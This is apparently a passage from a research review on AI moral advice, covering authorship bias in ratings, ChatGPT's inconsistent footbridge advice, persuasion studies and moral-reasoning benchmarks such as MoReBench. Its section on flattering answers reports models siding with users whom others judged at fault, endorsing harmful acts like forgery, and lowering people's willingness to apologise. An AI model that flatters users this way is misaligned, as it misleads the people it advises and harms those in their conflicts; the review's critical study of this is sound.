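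That comparison is possible for pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures and were then asked for their favourite. People had judged their own favourite to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 55 per cent of the time. The gap was about as large for pictures that AI had made, so it can't be due only to people recognising famous paintings.

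Chen and colleagues give four possible explanations for the link between enjoying a picture and thinking that a person made it. Thinking that a person made it may increase the enjoyment, or people may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. Something else, such as a sense of intention in the picture, may produce both. People may also just want their answers to be consistent.

Their results fit more than one of these explanations. After adjustment for each person's habits and each picture's general appearance, the gap was 25 points among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, as one would expect if prejudice spoiled their enjoyment. But it was still 17 points among those with the highest opinion, who had much less reason to mark a picture down.

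Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people rated each poem before guessing its source. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written the poem. This suggests that people decided how much they liked a poem before they guessed its source, but the consent form had mentioned authorship, so they may already have been guessing while they rated.

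Randomly assigned labels can show whether belief about the source affects ratings, because a reader's opinion of a text can't influence which label it gets. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), labels shifted people's judgements of literary passages by 13.7 percentage points in favour of those labelled as human work.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a smaller effect for relationship advice. Participants read advice from humans and GPT-4 that was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or unlabelled. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the human advice averaged 3.64 under the human label and 3.52 under the AI label, while GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 and 3.91. GPT-4 therefore led by 0.4 to 0.5 points under either label. Ratings were only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher under the human label than under the AI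 label, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

Two features of the study call for caution about this result. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of their 931 participants for misremembering the instructions, which included the label, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. Each participant also saw only one label, and might have reacted more strongly to texts labelled "human" and "AI" side by side.

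Believing that an AI wrote an answer can lower a reader's rating of it, as Meincke and colleagues also found when they disclosed the source. But the evidence on advice suggests the effect is modest, and the gaps Garcia and colleagues found probably also reflect some readers who disliked an answer first and then decided a machine had written it.

### Length, typos and "I"

Garcia and colleagues' readers guessed the source from fairly simple cues. They tended to attribute longer answers to a machine, and answers with typos or first-person pronouns to a human. These cues were useful because the models did write longer answers, make few spelling mistakes and use "I" less often. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that, among readers who received no feedback on their guesses, those who expected AI to write grammatically were better at recognising its work.

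The article is inconsistent about whether the same cues affected agreement. According to the abstract, length, typos, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit words influenced both detection and agreement, but according to the introduction, length, typos and pronouns predicted only what readers believed about the source. The results largely support the introduction. The researchers tested these three features in each collection and found only one significant link with agreement, for first-person pronouns in the third collection, described below.

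The introduction then goes too far in the other direction, proposing that these features change how acceptable an answer seems by changing the reader's guess about its source. If so, they should correlate at least weakly with agreement. Suppose readers attribute 70 per cent of long answers and 40 per cent of short ones to a machine, and a "machine" guess lowers agreement by 20 points. Agreement should then be about 6 points lower for long answers than for short ones (0.3 × 20). Perhaps the real difference was too small to detect, or the fuller reasons in long answers offset it. Guessing "machine" may also not lower agreement very much, which would fit the experiment on relationship advice.

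These results are weak evidence against the 2025 reply's claim that style explains GPT-4's lead over the students. Length and typos are only a small part of style, and nobody measured whether the answers were calm, orderly or well phrased.

### Words about lives and deaths

To study vocabulary, the researchers trained a classifier on the words in each answer to predict its source, the reader's guess and the reader's agreement. They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from individual words.

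The word "appropriate" was a strong sign of a machine, and readers noticed it. The models often repeated the wording of the question. For example, when asked about leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 began by saying that it was not appropriate to leave him there to preserve the upholstery. Words such as "additionally" and "reason" were also signs of a machine.

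Cost-benefit words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. The abstract's claim that this vocabulary "influenced" agreement is too strong, because the words often appear in answers to the personal scenarios, where readers were most likely to reject the proposed harm. A reader who disagrees with "Yes, because it saves five lives" is probably objecting to killing the one person, and would object just as much if the answer said "Yes, because five is more than one".

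Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may have disliked cost-benefit reasoning because they expected it from an AI. People seem to have that expectation, but it isn't needed to explain why they reject an answer that favours pushing a man off a bridge. The models were also no more utilitarian than the human writers, and a model's answer can mention the five lives at stake and still be against pushing him.

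### Answers rewritten to look human

For the third collection, the researchers prompted davinci-003 to rewrite davinci-002's answers in simple language and under 120 characters, keeping the meaning and making an occasional spelling mistake. Another 77 readers judged the rewritten answers alongside the human ones.

The rewriting made the machine harder to detect. In the personal moral cases, readers identified the source correctly less than 60 per cent of the time, though still more often than chance. They still treated typos as a sign of a human, even though both sources now made about the same number. They also still agreed more with answers they believed to be human.

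Rewriting the answers was the closest any of these studies came to giving readers the same moral reasons in two styles. In the personal cases, readers of the rewritten answers had no reliable preference for either source. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

The evidence for that is weak. Davinci-002's original answers had no significant lead in those cases either. The significant result comes from a comparison of all three collections, so it may be due to davinci-003, a different model with different verdicts. Cutting an answer to 120 characters probably removes some of its reasons as well as its polish. A fairer test would keep every reason and compare the original and rewritten answers directly.

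### Changes before publication and retired models

Garcia and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives more prominence to the models' own moral choices than the published article does. Its abstract reports a misalignment between people and models. Both tended to reject the utilitarian option in hard dilemmas, but the models were more sensitive to whether the harm was personal. The published article also reports this sensitivity, but focuses on how readers detect and judge the answers. The abstract of a revised preprint puts detection below 70 per cent, while the published abstract puts it below 75, which is consistent with the 71 per cent for davinci-003.

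The models were also old by the time the article appeared in August 2026. OpenAI shut both down on 4 January 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. That was nearly eight weeks before the researchers began collecting data from participants. Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of that generation and recommend repeating the tests with newer models.

The researchers expect readers' bias against explanations they think a machine wrote to be the finding most likely to hold for newer models, because they attribute it to people favouring their own group rather than to anything about GPT-3.5. But in the personal moral cases, the bias was absent among people who read explanations from the newer of the two models tested. If the bias depended only on how people feel about machines, it should have appeared there too.

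## What moral advice from a model does to its readers

Ratings measure what readers think of a moral text, not whether it changes their minds about the case. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who pads her expenses. The answer persuades him if it changes his mind. He may also come to trust the chatbot, meaning he thinks it honest and capable. Neither persuasion nor trust would show that the advice was good.

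### ChatGPT and the footbridge

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They used several wordings and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

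A week later, they showed each participant one of these answers, attributed to either an AI chatbot or an unnamed "moral advisor", followed by either the trolley case or the footbridge case. Combining the two cases, two verdicts, two stated sources and three versions of each verdict gave 24 conditions.

In the footbridge case, 63 per cent of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 25 per cent of those who read its argument against. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. The advice also shifted judgements in the trolley case.

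The gap was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral adviser, a difference that only just missed significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT may therefore have weakened its influence somewhat, although Krügel and colleagues describe the influence as almost the same for both sources.

Participants did not realise how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. Yet the judgements participants said they would have made without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read. The advice was assigned at random, so the two groups should have reported similar judgements if they had been able to discount its influence.

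The true size of the effect is uncertain. Every participant received advice, so the experiment shows the difference between two advised groups, not how far either moved. Most people normally reject pushing the man, so the argument for pushing probably accounted for more of the gap. The researchers also analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, leaving out everyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. People who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it. If the advice had no effect on anyone left out, and they were spread evenly across the conditions, the gap would shrink from 38 points to about 16, which would still be large for one short text.

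An inconsistent adviser can change many individual opinions without changing the average much. If half of users read ChatGPT's argument for pushing and half read its argument against, about 44 per cent would approve of pushing. If they all read the argument for it, 63 per cent would. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A consistent utilitarian lean could affect public opinion more than the contradictions of 2022 did, although contradictions are a clearer sign of poor moral competence.

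### Advice without the reasons

ChatGPT's answers might have influenced people because they contained arguments. The same three researchers tested this in a second experiment in May 2023, described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They took one answer for the sacrifice and one against, and made a second version of each by deleting everything except the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,269 people, who all judged the footbridge case. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the man.

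| Stated source | Form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | Recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | With argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | Recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The argument made no significant difference. A rough calculation from these percentages, averaging the two sources, puts its effect between −16 and +3 points, so the experiment was large enough to show that a substantial benefit from arguing is unlikely.

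Readers found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, ChatGPT's advice averaged 3.95 with the argument and 3.29 without it, and the moral adviser's advice showed a similar difference. The argument improved people's opinion of the advice but didn't make them more likely to follow it, and ratings alone would not have shown the second result.

Krügel and colleagues think that people in a painful dilemma take any advice they get and justify their choice afterwards. As evidence, they note that participants who followed advice that came with an argument found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from the moral adviser (3.79), although the texts were identical. The researchers suggest that these participants were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority.

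A simpler explanation is that people may demand more of a chatbot before they follow its advice, so those who did follow it would be the ones who found its argument especially convincing. Krügel and colleagues reply that random assignment rules this out, but they randomized only the source of the advice, not whether participants followed it. Among all participants, the difference in plausibility was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

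The experiment is evidence against the idea that a model changes minds mainly through well-phrased reasons, at least in the footbridge case. But that case is unusual because the recommendation, that it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, already includes the main argument for it. Advice such as "You should tell your sister about the loan" includes no reason. The arguments in the experiment were also not particularly deep, as Krügel and colleagues remark, and better ones might have had more effect.

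Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, moved to everyday choices between one's own interest and other people's. In one of their three studies, participants dealt with a language model that defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons again persuaded people no more than none. Absurd reasons may have persuaded them less, so readers seem to notice when a justification is terrible. (*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises this as low adoption of badly justified advice, which is more definite than the researchers' own "may actively undermine".)

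Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the model, accepting a verdict because the model gave it instead of weighing its reasons for themselves. This worries them because merely deferring does not improve a person's understanding of the moral question. However, a bare recommendation can also prompt people to think of reasons. For example, a man whose phone tells him to pick up the litter he has just walked past can easily see why he should. To distinguish deference from prompting, researchers could use cases in which the best reason is hard to find, and ask participants afterwards to explain their verdicts.

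In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, by contrast, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found that people conformed considerably more to moral advice when it came with a sentence or two of justification (*d* = 0.80). Participants in Russia considered 18 trolley-type dilemmas and heard answers from a recorded robotic voice, which they took for an AI system. One group heard only the answers, and another also heard the justifications. In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice's answers went against common moral opinion. Perhaps a reason matters more when the advice is surprising.

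But the experiment had only 165 participants in total, and its measure of conformity is puzzling. The researchers describe conformity as closeness to the answers of a control group that received no advice, yet they designed the voice's answers to contradict that group. Until someone explains this, the two larger experiments on the footbridge and on everyday choices deserve more weight.

### Following an adviser without trusting it

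In another of their studies, Landes and colleagues showed people the same model-written advice, attributed either to a language model or to a human philosopher. People trusted the philosopher more but followed the advice equally in both cases. In the remaining study, a model first gave either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of that advice did not detectably change how persuasive the model's next recommendation was, which would be surprising if people defer to advisers because they think them competent. The researchers suggest that people instead judge each response separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

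*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties and prohibitions, such as not killing one person to save others).

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. However, the advice did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

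These results suggest that disclosing AI authorship protects readers less than the ratings imply, since readers who rate a text lower because they think a machine wrote it may be almost as likely to adopt its verdict.

### Flattering answers about personal conflicts

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and relatives. *Tailored to you* cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In such conversations, a model may simply take the user's side.

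Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first collected 11 models' answers to three sets of material and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

Cheng and colleagues report that, on 3,027 general requests for advice, models endorsed the user 48 per cent more than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, so with a human rate of 39 per cent, the models' average would be about 87 per cent, more than twice as high. These rates exclude answers that took no explicit side, and a typical model took a side in only 885 cases. They report the same pattern with other ways of counting.

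The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but 51 per cent of the models' responses cleared them. The Decoder quotes a post by someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home because there are no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

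Random guessing would also have cleared about half the writers, so the 51 per cent alone is not enough to tell whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. That would also require the models' verdicts on posts where the forum had cleared the writer. The models' answers to general requests for advice are better evidence that they lean towards the user.

The third set described harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document. When the models took a side, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

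The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after endorsement than after criticism. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity), which runs from 0 to 7.

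| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

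Willingness to repair means being willing to apologise, do something to improve the situation and change one's own behaviour. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical answer, 75 per cent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral answers as approval. A person who asks whether she was wrong to leave her cousin off the guest list, and receives only tips for planning the party, may well conclude that she did nothing wrong.

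A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot's manner alone also had little effect in the experiment on stress. People gave an answer more moral trust (by 1.09 points) when they were told a human had written it, but flattery swayed them about as much when they were told it came from an AI.

### Whether the better advice gets the higher rating

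The blind comparisons with students and with Appiah had no independent standard for deciding which text was better. Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts have one, because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The two answers were also similar in style. GPT-4o had originally taken the user's side in all four cases, according to the article's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then had it write a critical answer in the same style, using the arguments from the human reply.

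People rated the flattering answer higher than the critical one and trusted its source more. If ratings reflected the quality of the moral advice, the critical answer should have done at least as well. Of the three reasons for preferring a text, agreement is the most likely explanation.

The flattering answers also mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. An adviser with any moral sensitivity should recognise that the other person in a quarrel matters morally. Any objection readers had to the omission did not outweigh the appeal of being told they were right. Participants called the adviser objective, fair or honest about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them.

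This is the most direct evidence so far that ratings can favour the worse advice, but it depends on the forum being right. The researchers chose posts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, which may have selected for debatable cases. Even after reading the critical answer, participants in the first experiment placed themselves at about 3.3 on the seven-point scale from wrong to right, only slightly closer to wrong than to right. Someone who sincerely thinks the forum was too harsh is not mistaken to prefer the answer that says so.

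The live chats are more realistic but a weaker test of the ratings, because nobody had independently judged who was at fault and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them the "flattering" model gave the better advice.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were also judging advice about their own conduct, real or imagined, whereas the people who preferred GPT-4's explanation of the robbery had no personal reason to excuse the robber. The study's results therefore apply most clearly to people who consult a model about their own troubles. They may also apply to Meincke and colleagues' participants, who imagined themselves as the letter-writer.

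Flattery also affected the ratings only modestly. In the live chats, the critical model's answers still averaged roughly 5 out of 7 for quality, so people did not simply reject advice they disliked. But a half-point bias is enough to reverse a slight lead such as GPT-4o's over Appiah. The bias could also affect the models themselves, since Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models to satisfy users immediately may be rewarding flattery.

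Cheng and colleagues took some of their human answers from Howe and colleagues' data, the source of the earlier comparison between ChatGPT and newspaper columnists. Across the whole set, models endorsed the user much more often than the human advisers did, so Howe's readers may have preferred ChatGPT partly because it was more lenient.

### Donations to Save the Children

Influence over moral choices can also serve a good cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

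Talking to the model raised the average donation by 21p compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, while talking to the canvassers raised it by 7p. More people gave something after talking to the model, and those who gave donated more. Participants also found the model more empathetic and its arguments stronger. Ratings and influence rose together here, but the researchers point out that people may have rated their partner highly because they felt convinced.

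The donations show that the model was good at asking for money, but not that it gave good moral advice. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed it to seek donations by explaining what a gift achieves, and they tested only one charity. A good adviser would sometimes tell people to keep the pound, for example if they were behind on rent.

In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Someone discussing a policy may learn, or seem to learn, facts that bear on it, whereas the footbridge case supplies every fact the reader needs. This difference may explain why the political results seem to conflict with the finding that bare advice works as well as reasoned advice.

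About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from it. The estimated difference between the two was 1.4p, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so the model's original lead of nearly 15p had mostly or entirely disappeared.

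## Tests that score moral reasoning instead of asking which text people prefer

Ratings, changes of opinion and donations measure how a text affects people. To find out whether a model reasons well about morality, researchers need tests that it can't pass just by writing pleasant or persuasive text. These tests can check whether the model identifies the relevant facts, covers the considerations that experts think essential, or gives the same verdict when the wording changes in a way that makes no moral difference.

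### What 69 evaluations measured

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models.

| What the researchers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model for verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Scored the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
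| Tested moral sensitivity | 23 | 33% |
| Used some form of moral Turing test | 7 | 10% |
| Tested whether the model looks for missing information | 3 | 4% |

These tests often scored models against the judgements of people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single right answer for a model to match. They would rather test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons and judges similar cases alike.

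They also report that none of the papers checked whether a model's stated reasons were its actual grounds for the verdict. Researchers could test this by changing the facts of a case. If a model's stated reason for condemning a lie is that it cost the victim money, they can remove the loss and ask again. If the verdict doesn't soften at all, it probably didn't depend on the money.

The figure for moral sensitivity is generous, because most of those 23 papers gave the model a short case containing little except the facts that matter. The robbery at gunpoint that GPT-4 and the students explained is an example. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging". They found only one paper, from 2021, in which a model had to pick out the moral facts from a raw stream of information. They say, figuratively, that packaging a case does 99 per cent of the work for the model and then tests it on the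 last 1 per cent.

Suppose an adviser reads: "My elderly neighbour is handing her savings to a telephone fraudster. She has asked me not to tell her daughter. Should I?" The adviser only has to weigh the neighbour's safety against her wish for privacy. In real life, the same problem might arrive like this:

"Mrs Hale is painting her kitchen yellow and wants a lift to the garden centre, because her tomatoes need canes. She'd like to stop at the bank on the way, as we did on Monday and Wednesday. Martin from the fraud department has been very patient with her on the phone, and he says her money will be safe once it's all out of the account. She hasn't told her daughter, who fusses. I'm rather busy this week. Do I have to take her?"

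An adviser could answer the question with a kind, well-organised paragraph about helping neighbours without neglecting oneself. Readers who were also thinking about the lift might rate it highly, but Mrs Hale would lose her savings.

### Buried facts and the comparison with philosophers

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar tried to test this ability with two colleagues in *Discerning What Matters*, which they posted in June 2025 and presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2026. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks. In Mrs Hale's case, a respondent would have to:

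1. identify the morally relevant features, such as the repeated withdrawals and Martin's instructions, and leave out the tomatoes;
2. divide 100 points among those features according to their importance;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. combine the reasons into a verdict, perhaps that the driver should refuse to go to the bank and help her ring its official number;
5. say what else it would help to know, such as how much money has already gone.

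The researchers gave these tasks to six models: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 (all from 2024), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered 12 cases from published research. For each case, the researchers kept the best human answer and each model's first answer. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and said which did better on each task.

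The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, so they could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-4o rewrote the stories to remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher chose the best. The comparison included answers from another 22 members of the public and from professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people judged the answers.

The article reports the results as log-odds, so a model with coefficient *β* beats the human answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*β*). The table converts the coefficients for the first task, identifying the relevant features, into each model's expected win rate against the human answer.

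| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

On the published cases, no model did reliably worse than people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. The models still explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people, and Gemini did better at asking for missing information.

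The researchers call this a "striking reversal", which is rather strong. Even Claude would win about four comparisons in ten on the new cases, and GPT-4o and o1 only lost their lead. Claude's two deficits are also the only ones sure to survive a correction for the number of comparisons. (GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it had rewritten the cases.)

The cause of the change is also unclear. The new cases were less neatly packaged, but they were also unfamiliar to the models and had different human authors. The models would look worse if the second group included better writers. A more direct test would give the same models packaged and unpackaged versions of each case, as with Mrs Hale.

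The method also resembles the rating studies more than its list of tasks suggests, because members of the public still chose the better text. The researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced these choices, and suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or the reverse. But style doesn't explain the change between the experiments well, because if polish helped the models equally both times, something else must have got worse.

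The philosophers did no better than the public on any task, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their reasoning may have been no better, or the judges may not have recognized that it was better.

### Experts' criteria for a good answer

*MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning about 1,000 scenarios against expert criteria instead of asking readers which answer they prefer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the 23,018 criteria. Each scenario has at least 20, and a second expert reviewed each set. Some scenarios call for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to decide for itself.

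Each criterion has a weight from +1 to +3 if a good answer should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if a good answer should not. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right, by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. For Mrs Hale, suppose the experts write four:

| Invented criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises that Martin may be a fraudster | +3 |
| Considers Mrs Hale's right to manage her own money | +2 |
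| Suggests ringing the bank on its official number | +1 |
| Advises taking her bank card without asking | −3 |

An answer that spots the fraud and suggests the call, but ignores her right to decide, gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points out of 9, or 78 per cent. The kind paragraph about lifts gets 3 out of 9, all for not recommending theft. Good prose earns no points by itself, although the experts reward clear and systematic reasoning.

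Unlike rating studies, this method largely prevents agreement with the verdict from raising the score. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The average scores for the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also report a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters per answer. A model averaging 70 per cent with 2,000-character answers would drop to 35. The correction is crude because some cases need more words than others, but the rating studies seldom corrected for length at all.

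Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with human experts' decisions, it scored 76 in its worst category, so it is usable as a judge but makes a fair number of mistakes.

The researchers tested 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that their moral reasoning was lacking. Neither larger models nor those with higher scores in mathematics and science reliably did better. The models also favoured some moral theories, particularly Kant's and Bentham's, over others.

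It is hard to say how poor these results are without a human score. Zhu and Lazar report that models' answers typically satisfy about 60 to 75 per cent of the human criteria. The experts' own scores of 0.53 and 0.55 look lower, but the comparison may be misleading because the scale is unclear. The article describes a scale from 0 to 100, while its printed formula allows scores from −1 to 1, where 0.53 would be equivalent to about 77 per cent.

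### Models that write the criteria

Lazar, a co-author of both the survey and *Discerning What Matters*, took a more favourable view in 2026. He and Zhu argue that MoReBench gave philosophers and models different tasks, since the philosophers listed what a good answer should contain and the models had to write one. Nobody includes every relevant point in one answer, and an adviser who did would be tiresome.

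Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' criteria the models' lists covered. The table compares this coverage with the scores of the models' ordinary answers on the same 100 cases.

| Model | Ordinary answer | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 71.9% | 83.6% |
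| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that models can produce most of the considerations philosophers think of. But the small models did nearly as well as the large ones, and Mistral 7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would be surprising if the lists measured moral reasoning as a whole. It is more likely that most language models can identify what might matter, and that selecting and organising it is harder. Zhu and Lazar say that the two tasks test different abilities.

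Zhu and Lazar also counted considerations that appeared on only one side. In 100 cases, 11 models produced 5,748 that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers produced 2,542 that the models had missed. The cases were chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most original points in them, which makes the result more impressive. However, GPT-5.4 helped decide which points counted as original, and it also had the best ratio (4.4 to 1). A separate comparison of the texts had to confirm each decision, which reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it. It's also unclear how many of the extra points belonged in a good answer.

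Their last argument is that 44 per cent of the human criteria break MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Some of that increase is surely fair, since a good answer shouldn't fail for phrasing a point differently. But general criteria are also easier to meet. An answer about Mrs Hale could satisfy "considers possible financial harm" by mentioning the price of petrol, without satisfying the more specific "recognises that Martin may be a fraudster".

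### The same dilemma under different labels

A model can mention every consideration on an expert's list and still reach its verdict for some other reason. Researchers can look for such reasons by changing a morally irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested whether relabelling the options changes a model's choices in dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model has to choose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. When the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B, from 2023, changed its choice in 53 per cent of dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from 2024, did so in 20 per cent.

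Oh and Demberg also tried other trivial changes, such as different punctuation, making 16 versions in all. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to every version in only 12.6 per cent of dilemmas. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, did so in 1.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B almost never did. Requiring all 16 answers to match is a strict test. If each of the other 15 versions had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing a model's answer, the model would give 16 identical answers only 21 per cent of the time (0.9^15).

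The models had less trouble when one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B then chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with "Case" labels and 94 per cent with letters, averaged over versions. It could follow the instructions, so Oh and Demberg conclude that it failed at the moral reasoning the dilemmas required.

Oh and Demberg's results also allow a kinder interpretation, because Llama 3.1 70B was most stable where there was the best moral reason to choose consistently. They compared three versions of a dilemma at a time and counted it as unstable unless all three answers matched. Random answers would be unstable 75 per cent of the time. In dilemmas where the two groups of victims differed in only one respect, the model's rate was 70 per cent for gender, 59 per cent for fitness, 22 per cent for number, and 16 per cent when the choice was between people and pets.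 Someone who thinks that a man's life and a woman's life matter equally has no reason to choose consistently between them.

That only partly excuses the model. It changed its answer in about a fifth of the cases about numbers, and a competent judge could have refused to choose between a man and a woman. Oh and Demberg demanded a one-word answer, but they would prefer models to decline such choices, as Llama 2 13B usually did.

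### A bias towards inaction and a bias towards "no"

People often judge harm from doing something more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models have a stronger omission bias than people do. They first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models in the preprint were GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Claude 3 (2024). The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in moral dilemmas they usually preferred inaction.

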